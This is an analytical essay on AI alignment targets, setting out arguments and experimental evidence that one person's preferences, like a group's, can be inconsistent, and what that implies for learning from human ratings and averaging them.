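Cederborg, who analyses proposed alignment targets in online discussions, thinks that talk of what humanity wants hides a basic confusion. An AI that extrapolates Ines's wishes starts with one person who can want things, whereas humanity is billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements. They become a single entity with wishes only after someone has chosen a rule for combining them. *The Macro Polity* treats the electorate as a single actor in this sense, which may help political scientists predict what it will do but doesn't show that it has wishes for an AI to serve.

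Cederborg concludes that an AI could do exactly what a group wants and still be extremely bad for the individuals in it. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer none of his cells to survive. An AI that serves Gregg will destroy all his cells, even if it was built correctly. Cederborg says we should be no more surprised if an AI that serves humanity, as some rule defines it, harms individual humans. So it would be a mistake to assume that any such harm must come from a faulty definition that a clever AI would notice and fix.

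Another participant in the discussion agreed that combining people's values requires a value-laden choice, and argued that whoever makes that choice is aligning the AI to their own idea of what is good, so the AI serves one person rather than society. Like Herd, this participant preferred an AI that follows instructions. Cederborg replied that some proposals for serving a group do just serve one person's wishes, but that others would create a real group target. Cederborg added that building an instruction-following AI first wouldn't rule out those proposals, because people could use it to build an AI with a group target later.

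Cederborg is right that the rule has to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky concedes something similar when he writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But the comparison with cells is too strong, because a population's target depends on its members' wishes, while Gregg's cells have no wishes to consult. A rule can also give members extra protection, for example by letting a determined minority block a change. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it makes harm to individuals less likely than the comparison suggests. The argument matters much more for an AI with power over everybody's future than for an assistant's default tone, which Ines can change if she dislikes it.

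## The case that one person's preferences are no better defined than a group's

The night before her presentation, Ines wants comfort, but the next morning she wishes someone had made her practise. On a third view of alignment targets, conflicts like this make one person much like a small group. Anyone aligning an AI to Ines has to decide which of her wishes count, much as a company has to decide which wishes count among millions of users. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay that models the mind as several interacting agents, argues that if this model is even plausible, researchers should probably broaden their work on how AI could learn people's values.

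Much of the evidence comes from experiments with gambles, because researchers can easily check whether a person's answers about them fit together.

### Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

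- Safe bet: a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

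Carelessness alone doesn't explain these reversals, because they mostly went in one direction. Students who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 83 percent of the time, but those who had chosen the long shot put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 percent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried a model in which each student truly preferred one bet and sometimes made mistakes when choosing or pricing, but no combination of true preferences and error rates could produce the results. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

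A student in a later experiment, who played for real money, showed both noise and a systematic reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he priced a long shot at 500, then 650, then 550 points. He priced the safe bet at 400 each time, yet always chose it over the long shot. His price for the long shot varied by as much as 150 points, but it never fell below his price for the bet he preferred.

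Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. They start at $16 for the long shot and only $4 for the safe bet. When choosing, they have no such starting point, so they can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The size of the possible win affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices.

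These look like constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question instead of recalling them from a settled view. If so, there may be no single ranking in a student's mind for both questions to reveal. The same could be true of Ines. Her choices between pairs of replies might favour gentleness, while her ratings of one reply at a time favour bluntness, and asking her both questions a hundred times wouldn't show which answer was the real one. (Ghafouri and colleagues' 2026 study of inconsistent ratings of AI responses raises a similar worry.)

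Asking more people doesn't help either, because the group's preference also depended on the question. In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time, but when they priced both bets, they priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time.

### Going round in a circle

A person's choices can also fail to fit together when every question has the same form. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, described an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners ranked as follows:

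| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Partner X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and beauty, and Z beats X on beauty and wealth. So a student who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three traits will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Seventeen of the students made exactly these choices.

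May compared this to a majority vote in which each quality counts as one vote. Three voters who each judged by a different quality would produce the same circle, even though each voter's preferences were consistent. Ines could produce it alone if she judged replies by their accuracy, kindness and brevity. No set of scores could then describe her preferences, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

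### A changing mind can look like an inconsistent one

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that psychologists have mistaken a lot of ordinary variation for inconsistency. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the nearer place. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her ranking changes with the day but is consistent on any one day.

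The same explanation could account for May's result. Suppose each student thought about only one quality at a time, picked at random for each pair. Two of the three qualities favour X over Y, so the student would choose X with probability 2/3, and likewise for the other two steps of the circle. The chance of completing the whole circle is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27} \approx 30\%$$

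or about 18 students out of 62. May found 17. This doesn't prove that the students thought this way, but it shows that people who are consistent at every moment could have given these answers.

Regenwetter and colleagues test for real inconsistency by asking the same person about each pair many times. If a person's ranking varies but is consistent at each moment, the probabilities of their choices must satisfy

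$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

Suppose someone's preferences vary over time but are consistent at any given moment. If they pick A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, they must hold both preferences at least 80 percent of the time, so they must pick A over C at least that often. If they pick A over C only 70 percent of the time, variation alone can't explain their choices.

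When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, only one of eight people clearly failed, although Tversky had selected them for seeming prone to circular choices. They then ran their own version with 18 unselected students, who each made 818 choices. One student failed, on two of the three sets of gambles, no more than they would expect by chance. The test caught about three quarters of the inconsistent patterns that they simulated. But they admit that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the data too.

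Other experiments designed to detect circular preferences have also found them. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports an experiment designed to exclude several other explanations of preference reversals, including the difference between choosing and pricing. It still found systematic violations of transitivity. *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries inspired by a mathematical paradox. Suppose A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A usually pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The study found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choices between such lotteries, even after considering explanations based on random variation in people's choices.

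Carefully designed options can lead people to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but there is only weak evidence that they do this in everyday life. Even so, a single person isn't necessarily a simple target for alignment. Regenwetter and colleagues model a consistent chooser as a mixture of different rankings, which could also describe a population of voters. They point out that majority preferences across one person's rankings over time can be circular, just as they can be across voters.

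Ines still has an advantage over a group, because she is in only one mood at a time. Jim can please his adviser every time if he knows what day it is, but Ines and her neighbour may want incompatible things at the same moment. Her moods conflict seriously only when a decision made in one mood has effects that last into another.

### Which self should the system serve?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses tells his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this a standard example of a person binding a future self. If the sailors had always obeyed their captain's latest order, they would have untied him and lost him to the Sirens. Both orders come from Ulysses, so knowing whose orders to follow does not settle which one to obey.

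According to the online glossary entry *Multiple Selves*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the psychiatrist George Ainslie were among those who modelled self-control as conflict or bargaining between selves. In Ainslie's account, a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close. Suppose Ines can either take an evening off, which is worth 60 to her, or rehearse so that she gives a good presentation the next day, which is worth 100. She divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait. A week before the evening, the time off is worth 60/8, or 7.5, and the presentation 100/9, or about 11, so she plans to rehearse and asks her assistant to insist on it. On the evening itself, the time off is worth 60 and the presentation only 50, so she tells the assistant to cancel the rehearsal.

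Most people would probably side with the Ines who made the plan. It's harder to choose when a person's values have changed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities. Once he accepts, he can't change his mind. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want to leave the money to his children instead. Neither preference comes from confusion or temptation.

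Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and take a weighted average of their values. This brings several problems of group choice into a single life. Arrow's theorem, which limits how rankings can be combined, applies to selves as well as to voters. Pettigrew responds by counting how strongly each self cares about the options, not only how it ranks them. He then has to explain how to compare the strength of one self's feelings with another's, and how to set the weights. He rejects giving the present self all the weight, because a person could then never move away from their current values unless doing so served those values.

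In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short version for the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew says he must give some weight to his future selves, because his decisions affect them, and to any past selves whose sacrifices benefited him. But he accepts that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". An AI that serves Fernando would still have to choose the weights somehow. If it simply followed his latest instruction, it would give all the weight to the self who gave that instruction.

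### Behaviour can't separate what people want from how they reason

Suppose an AI could watch Ines until it predicted everything she would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it still couldn't work out what she wants without further assumptions. Behaviour depends both on a person's goals and on how well or badly they pursue them. If Ines practises her slides, either of these descriptions fits:

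1. She wants the presentation to go well, and does whatever best serves her goals.
2. She wants the presentation to go badly, and does whatever worst serves her goals.

Both descriptions also fit everything else she does, as long as the second reverses all her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann write *R* for a person's goals and *p* for the planner, the process that turns goals into behaviour. They define the reversed planner, −*p*, as one that treats every goal as its opposite, so that

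$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. That doesn't work here. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, because it just adds two reversals. A third description, in which Ines has no goals and merely happens to behave as she does, is probably simpler than any sensible account of her, which would have to describe all her biases in detail. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd descriptions are simple, but only argue that the sensible ones are complicated.)

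People rule out the second description because they already share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that somebody has to put them into the AI.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people's errors are random and less frequent when one option is much better. A model based on it will therefore treat a systematic error as a preference. If Ines scrolls on her phone until two in the morning every night, the model will treat that as what she wants. Less obvious cases are hard even for humans to judge. When students chose a safe bet over a long shot but asked a higher price for the long shot, we can't tell from their answers alone whether they made a mistake in choosing or in pricing.

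In principle, this result affects individuals and groups equally. Observing ten thousand users instead of one doesn't help, because the AI can reverse both the goals and the reasoning it attributes to every user and still predict everything they do. In practice, researchers can measure some biases in a population by asking two similar groups a question in two different ways and comparing the averages. Ines can't be in both groups, and Armstrong and Mindermann question whether anyone can measure such a bias in a single person. But an AI that serves a population also needs an assumption about how to combine its members' goals.

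Ines can tell the AI that her late nights are a mistake, which helps if the AI assumes that people are usually right about such things. But her statement is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### One body and one life

Ines may still be less divided than a group. She has one body, so this evening she either practises or doesn't. A group sometimes has to make a single choice too, but its members can go on wanting different things for decades, and the people who lose a vote may bear most of the burden. If Ines gives up her evening to practise, she also benefits by giving a better presentation. Pettigrew might say that her morning self owes her evening self something, but few people would think that one had exploited the other.

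A person can settle her conflicting wishes by thinking about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money, and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

The student with the varying prices was hard to persuade. Lichtenstein offered to sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 401. He would end up with neither bet and 149 points fewer, and she could repeat the trades as often as she liked. He laughed and conceded that his pattern of answers "ain't so good". But he didn't think the long shot was worth less than 400 points, and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

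These interviews are only modest evidence that reflection uncovers what people really want, because the interviewer pushed in one direction and the students may have constructed new preferences under pressure. Still, when Ines thinks it over and decides she would rather have blunt replies, her decision has an authority that a majority vote lacks, because she isn't overruling another person who will go on objecting. Pettigrew also notes that a person's selves can't vote tactically in his scheme, because it uses their true preferences rather than the ones they report. Members of a committee can discuss their disagreements and vote on them, but they can still misreport what they want, and they remain separate people.

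This works best when a person feels all the conflicting wishes at about the same time, as Ines does when she weighs comfort against practice. The retired Fernando can't help decide about his pension. His younger self can only imagine what he will want, and by the time the retired Fernando can object, it will be too late.

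## How consistently one person answers the same question

If Ines compares the blunt and gentle replies on Monday and again on Thursday, she may choose differently. The share of questions on which a person gives the same answer twice is called test-retest agreement, and it limits how much an AI can learn about someone from a single answer. Psychologists often measure it, and political scientists have long done so in opinion surveys, but researchers who collect human judgements to train AI seldom do. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation.

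### Judging the same AI responses twice

The closest test to Ines's case comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with a profile of themselves and notes on the past month. A model answered each query twice, once with the profile and notes and once without. Participants rated which reply they preferred on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them rated 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings.

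They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0 percent of the comparisons (51 of 75). When they had first called one reply much better, they chose it again 73.9 percent of the time (34 of 46). When they had called it only slightly better, they chose it again 58.6 percent of the time (17 of 29).

This test was very small. With 75 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, and the range is probably wider because the answers came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could also be due to chance. Some of the people counted as inconsistent may have said the second time that the replies were about the same, rather than reversing their choice. In the full study, participants rated 18 percent of pairs as about the same.

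But the researchers had picked pairs in which the assistant's memory made a substantial difference, so these people weren't wavering between two nearly identical replies.

People waver about as much when they label texts. *Consistency is Key* had 16 people label 200 short texts, then label them again two weeks later. The texts covered four tasks, and all were ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about. People gave the same label both times in 74.2 percent of cases, while two different people agreed in 66.7 percent. Matters of opinion and matters of language produced similar patterns, though the paper had expected them to differ. People were 74.4 percent consistent about whether a text was offensive and 72.6 percent consistent about whether one sentence followed from another. These results closely match those of an earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023),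 *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*.

Some judgements seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated the same pair much later with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. An average of 0.25 could still mean that one rating in four moved by a full point. The annotators were also rating similarity rather than preference, and someone can be sure that two responses are similar without knowing which one they prefer.

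### Ratings that contradict each other

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, both of which used rating scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated AI responses during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were.

They sort responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to say something. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
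- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms while answering. When an AI declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, one person rated its reply 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from not reading properly. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.
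- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and then 85 to an AI that agreed with a political opinion.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

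The researchers selected the 44 cases for being contradictory, so these numbers don't measure how often people contradict themselves. To get a rate, they would also need to count the identical replies that people rated consistently. They do report that people gave conflicting scores to 136 of 683 similar pairs, or about 20 percent, but only 65 of those 136 pairs contained identical replies. In the others, the replies differed, so different scores may have been reasonable.

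The classification also depends heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference about the content, so they put every contradictory rating of a greeting or a thank-you in that group. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same to an observer. The surrounding conversation might matter too, since a cheerful offer of help may deserve a high score at the start of a chat and a low one after the assistant has failed to help.

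In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that worded the same request differently. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate a reactor's boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

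Changing the wording sometimes shifted the group's average rating and sometimes changed individual ratings while barely moving the average. The average rating for the reactor request fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual changes almost cancelled out.

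Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judge content to be less harmful. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers simulated small panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If this is right, treating inconsistency as noise that can be ignored would make an AI too permissive.

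This result doesn't come from repeated questions either. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and counted people as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme compared with their overall variation. Someone who thinks some privacy questions are innocent and others are dangerous would look inconsistent by this measure, and would also give lower ratings than someone who considers all of them dangerous. So the 13.2 points may partly reflect the difference between raters who draw distinctions and raters who are severe, and a company that filtered out the "inconsistent" raters could lose some of its most careful judges. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

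### Easy choices and close calls

The most thorough repeat test concerns a moral choice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether anyone depended on them. Six of the 60 choices in each session were the same every time, except that the patients and their details appeared in a different order. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks.

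The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in the first and 52 in the second. They also dropped any session in which someone failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose a decade of life by receiving it. The people who remained were probably more conscientious than average.

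Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as how often a person gave their more frequent answer to the same choice. In the second study, stability was 99.0 to 99.6 percent for three easy choices, on which nearly everyone agreed, and 85.8 to 87.9 percent for three contested ones. Stability was higher for the contested choices in the first study, at 89.7 to 95.3 percent, but only one of those had really divided people. Some people split their answers to a contested choice evenly between the two patients, while others always chose the same one. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

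In one contested choice, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3 years and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. People chose A 53 percent of the time. Their repeated answers show whether they had settled views, which that figure alone can't. If people had tossed a coin each time, their stability would have been about 60 percent, because one side usually comes up a little more often by luck. It was actually 86 percent, so most of the division came from lasting disagreement between people.

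Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

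But the comparison understates how distinctive people are. The models of the same person each learned from one session of about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all their sessions. Training on so few answers causes errors even when a person is perfectly consistent. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time.

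### How predictable one person can be

The kidney study reports how often people give their usual answer, while the memory study reports how often two answers match. To put them on one scale, suppose that Ines gives her usual answer with probability *p* each time, and that each answer is independent of the others. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

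If *p* is 0.86, as in the contested kidney choices, the probability that two answers match is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 percent. That is much closer than 86 percent to the 68 percent in the memory study.

The true rate for the kidney choices is probably a little higher, because some people are more stable than others. If half of them always gave the same answer and the other half gave their usual answer 72 percent of the time, average stability would still be 86 percent, but two answers from the same person would match about 80 percent of the time. Two different people's answers to the contested choice between A and B would match only about half the time.

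The formula also works in reverse. If two answers match 68 percent of the time, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.68 - 1}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.6}{2} = 0.8$$

So a model that always predicted Ines's usual answer would match 80 percent of the answers she actually gave. That 80 percent is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given her inconsistency.

That calculation assumes she is equally consistent on every question. At the other extreme, she might have fixed answers to some questions and toss a coin on the rest. Her answers would match every time on the fixed questions and half the time on the others, so a match rate of 68 percent would mean that 36 percent of the questions were fixed:

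$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

A perfect model would be right every time on the fixed questions and half the time on the others, so its accuracy would also be 68 percent. Real people fall between these extremes, which puts the noise ceiling between 68 and 80 percent.

The table shows what the same reasoning gives for the other results. For the kidney choices, the noise ceiling is the stability the researchers measured, and the match rates are calculated as if everyone were equally stable.

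| Source | Question | Two answers match | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney, easy choices | 98–99% | about 99% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney, contested choices | 76–79% | 86–88% |
| *Consistency is Key* | Is this text offensive? | 74% | 74–85% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI replies, strong preferences | 74% | 74–85% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI replies, all preferences | 68% | 68–80% |
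| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI replies, slight preferences | 59% | 59–71% |

A model's accuracy can exceed the match rate, because the model has to predict only one inconsistent answer, whereas the match rate compares two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8 percent accuracy on strong preferences as approaching people's 73.9 percent agreement with themselves, but a better model might reach 85 percent.

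These ceilings are rough. With so few repeats, the ceiling for all preferences in the memory study could be anywhere from 57 to 88 percent. The answers may also not be independent. If Ines remembers what she said on Monday and repeats it, her answers will match too often and the calculated ceiling will be too high. Two studies cited in *Consistency is Key* found that people became less consistent as the gap between questions grew, possibly because they forgot their earlier answers. If Ines changed her mind between Monday and Thursday, her answers will match less often and the calculated ceiling could be too low, since a model that knew about the change could beat it.

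Even when the ceiling is low, it is possible to find out what Ines usually prefers by asking her the same question several times. If she gives her usual answer 80 percent of the time, a single answer matches it 80 percent of the time, but the majority of five independent answers matches it 94 percent of the time.

It costs a company much less to find out how inconsistent its annotators are. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the questions in a project with 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate an individual's consistency, while the memory study averaged 7.5 repeats per person.

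### Whether people keep their differences

A match rate reflects both what Ines shares with everyone else and what is distinctive about her. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to the easy kidney choices, so we learn almost nothing about individuals from the 99 percent stability of those answers. Research on attitudes to risk better separates the distinctive from the shared because it usually reports correlations, which are high only if the people who take more risks than others at first still do so later.

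*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was an estimated 0.61 when people described how willing they were to take risks, but only 0.25 when they did tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

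Reliability is roughly the correlation between two answers given close together. If the answers follow bell curves, a standard formula converts a correlation into the chance that both answers put someone on the same side of the average:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.61)}{\pi} \approx 0.71$$

If people were tested twice, their descriptions of themselves would put them on the same side of the average both times in 71 percent of cases. Their choices in tasks would do so in only 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reliability of people's reports of how often they did risky things varied even more by subject, and was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

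This is a problem for RLHF, which learns from choices. Ines's statement that she generally likes bluntness may show how she differs from other people more consistently than her choices between particular replies do. But she could describe herself wrongly in the same way every time. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk preference agreed poorly, so a person's reliable answer to one question may not predict their answer to a slightly different one.

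*Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) tested two choice tasks that measure patience and attitudes to risk. It found that both were highly reliable and that individuals' preferences were "remarkably stable over time". So the low average for choice tasks may partly reflect badly designed tasks.

Some of the variation may also have causes that researchers miss when they ask only occasionally. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured 2,266 people's patience and attitudes to risk every day during part of 2020. These preferences changed from day to day, along with COVID-19 hospital admissions, but looked stable in comparisons of the averages from different survey rounds. Someone who grew cautious as admissions rose would look inconsistent to a researcher who didn't know about the rise.

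### Carelessness, near-indifference and a change of mind

A person who gives different answers to the same question may have been careless, may have little preference between the options, or may have changed their mind. An AI that serves that person should respond differently in each case.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the wavering in the kidney study. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, stability in the second study was 92.1 percent, slightly below the 93.1 percent for all answers. On the contested choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in the choice between patients A and B. People do sometimes answer carelessly, though. Another PRISM participant gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. If Ines clicks carelessly, her assistant should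 give that answer little weight and perhaps ask again, because her preference hasn't changed.

The kidney study offers better evidence that people waver on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each patient feature, then used these weights to score the patients. On contested choices, people were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. In the memory study, people also stuck with slight preferences less often than with strong ones. The kidney study doesn't prove that closeness causes wavering, because the researchers didn't vary the gap in a controlled way.

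If Ines answers inconsistently because she hardly minds which reply she gets, her assistant will do little harm by picking the one she likes slightly less. Match rates then make her seem harder to serve than she is. A model that correctly predicts only 60 percent of her slight preferences may still please her nearly all the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply 75 percent of the time may have a weak preference that is worth learning.

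This reassurance has limits. Boerstler and colleagues point out that even when a person is indifferent between two kidney patients, the choice matters to the patients. Close calls also show exactly where someone switches from one option to the other, so an AI that ignored them would lose some of the most useful information about how that person decides. A close call may also matter a great deal to the person deciding. Ines might waver between comfort and practice because she badly wants both, so either reply would leave out something important to her. Her choices alone look the same whether she is torn or indifferent, so the assistant would have to ask how much she minds missing out on either.

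If Ines has really changed her mind, her old answers are misleading, and the assistant should rely mainly on her recent ones. Averaging the two would produce a reply that fits neither her old view nor her new one. Boerstler and colleagues think their participants did change how they made decisions between sessions, because models of the same person agreed with each other less than models of simulated people who followed a fixed rule. But the simulated people also never answered at random, so ordinary wavering could explain the difference.

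Two answers are too few to tell a change of mind from a passing mood. If Ines chooses the gentle reply on Monday and the blunt one on Thursday, she might choose either one the following week. If she keeps choosing the blunt one for a month, she has probably changed her mind. If she goes back and forth, the assistant would do better to find out what differs between the days.

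## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging Ines's answers over several days reduces occasion noise. Averaging one answer each from many people also reduces this noise, but it removes the lasting differences between those people as well. The resulting average suits a company choosing a default reply, but an assistant that serves only Ines needs to know how she differs from it. A simple statistical model shows how much the assistant loses by relying on the average, and how many of Ines's own answers it would need to do better.

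### Three errors

The three parts of a recorded answer can be written as a sum:

$$x = \mu + u + v$$

Here μ is the population's average, u is this person's stable difference from it, and v is the occasion noise. If the average user wants a bluntness of 5 out of 10, and Ines usually wants 7 but says 6 on Monday, then μ is 5, u is 2 and v is −1. The variance (average squared distance from the mean) of u across people is τ², and the variance of v across occasions is σ². In this model, u and v are independent.

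It gives the expected squared error of three estimates:

- If a company estimates the population's average from N people who answer once each, every answer misses μ by u + v. As before, averaging divides the variance of these misses by N, so the error is (τ² + σ²)/N.
- If it estimates Ines's usual answer from k of her own answers, each one misses by v alone, so the error is σ²/k.
- If it uses the population's average as a guess at one person's usual answer, it misses by u, so the error is τ² on average.

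The error of τ² doesn't shrink as more people answer. A company could survey everyone on Earth and still miss individual users by just as much. A user's own answers are therefore a better guide than the average when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} < \tau^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

One answer from Ines is enough to describe her if people differ a lot and answer consistently. But if people are much alike and answer erratically, the population average may describe her better than several of her own answers do.

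For attitudes to risk, whether one answer from a person is more accurate than the population average depends on how the attitude is measured. Reliability in this model is τ²/(τ² + σ²). Bagaïni and colleagues found a reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of themselves, which makes σ²/τ² about 0.64, so one answer is more accurate than the average. They found 0.25 for choice tasks, which makes the ratio 3, so the average is more accurate than one answer. If choices between AI replies were that noisy, Ines would have to answer the same question four times before the mean of her answers was more accurate than the population average.

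### Dividing up American political opinion

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates these variances for Americans' views on 13 political issues, including taxes, abortion and immigration. The data come from a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who questioned 1,137 people in January 2014 and 513 of them again about six weeks later. Each question offered a range of specific policies with the status quo in the middle, which left people less room to interpret the scale differently.

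On average across the issues, they divided the variation in answers as follows:

- Ideology, meaning whatever they could predict from a person's views on other issues, accounted for 14 percent.
- Idiosyncrasy, meaning views that were stable but didn't follow from the person's other views, accounted for 42 percent.
- Instability accounted for 45 percent.

Ideology and idiosyncrasy both persist from one interview to the next, so together they make up the stable individual difference. On a scale where the total variance is about 100, τ² is 56 and σ² is 45 (they add up to 101 because of rounding).

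One answer from a person therefore predicts that person's usual view slightly better than the population's average does, with an expected squared error of 45 rather than 56. But the average itself is far easier to measure than one person's view. A survey of 1,000 people would estimate the average with a squared error of about 0.1, while a company would need about 450 answers from one person to know their view as precisely.

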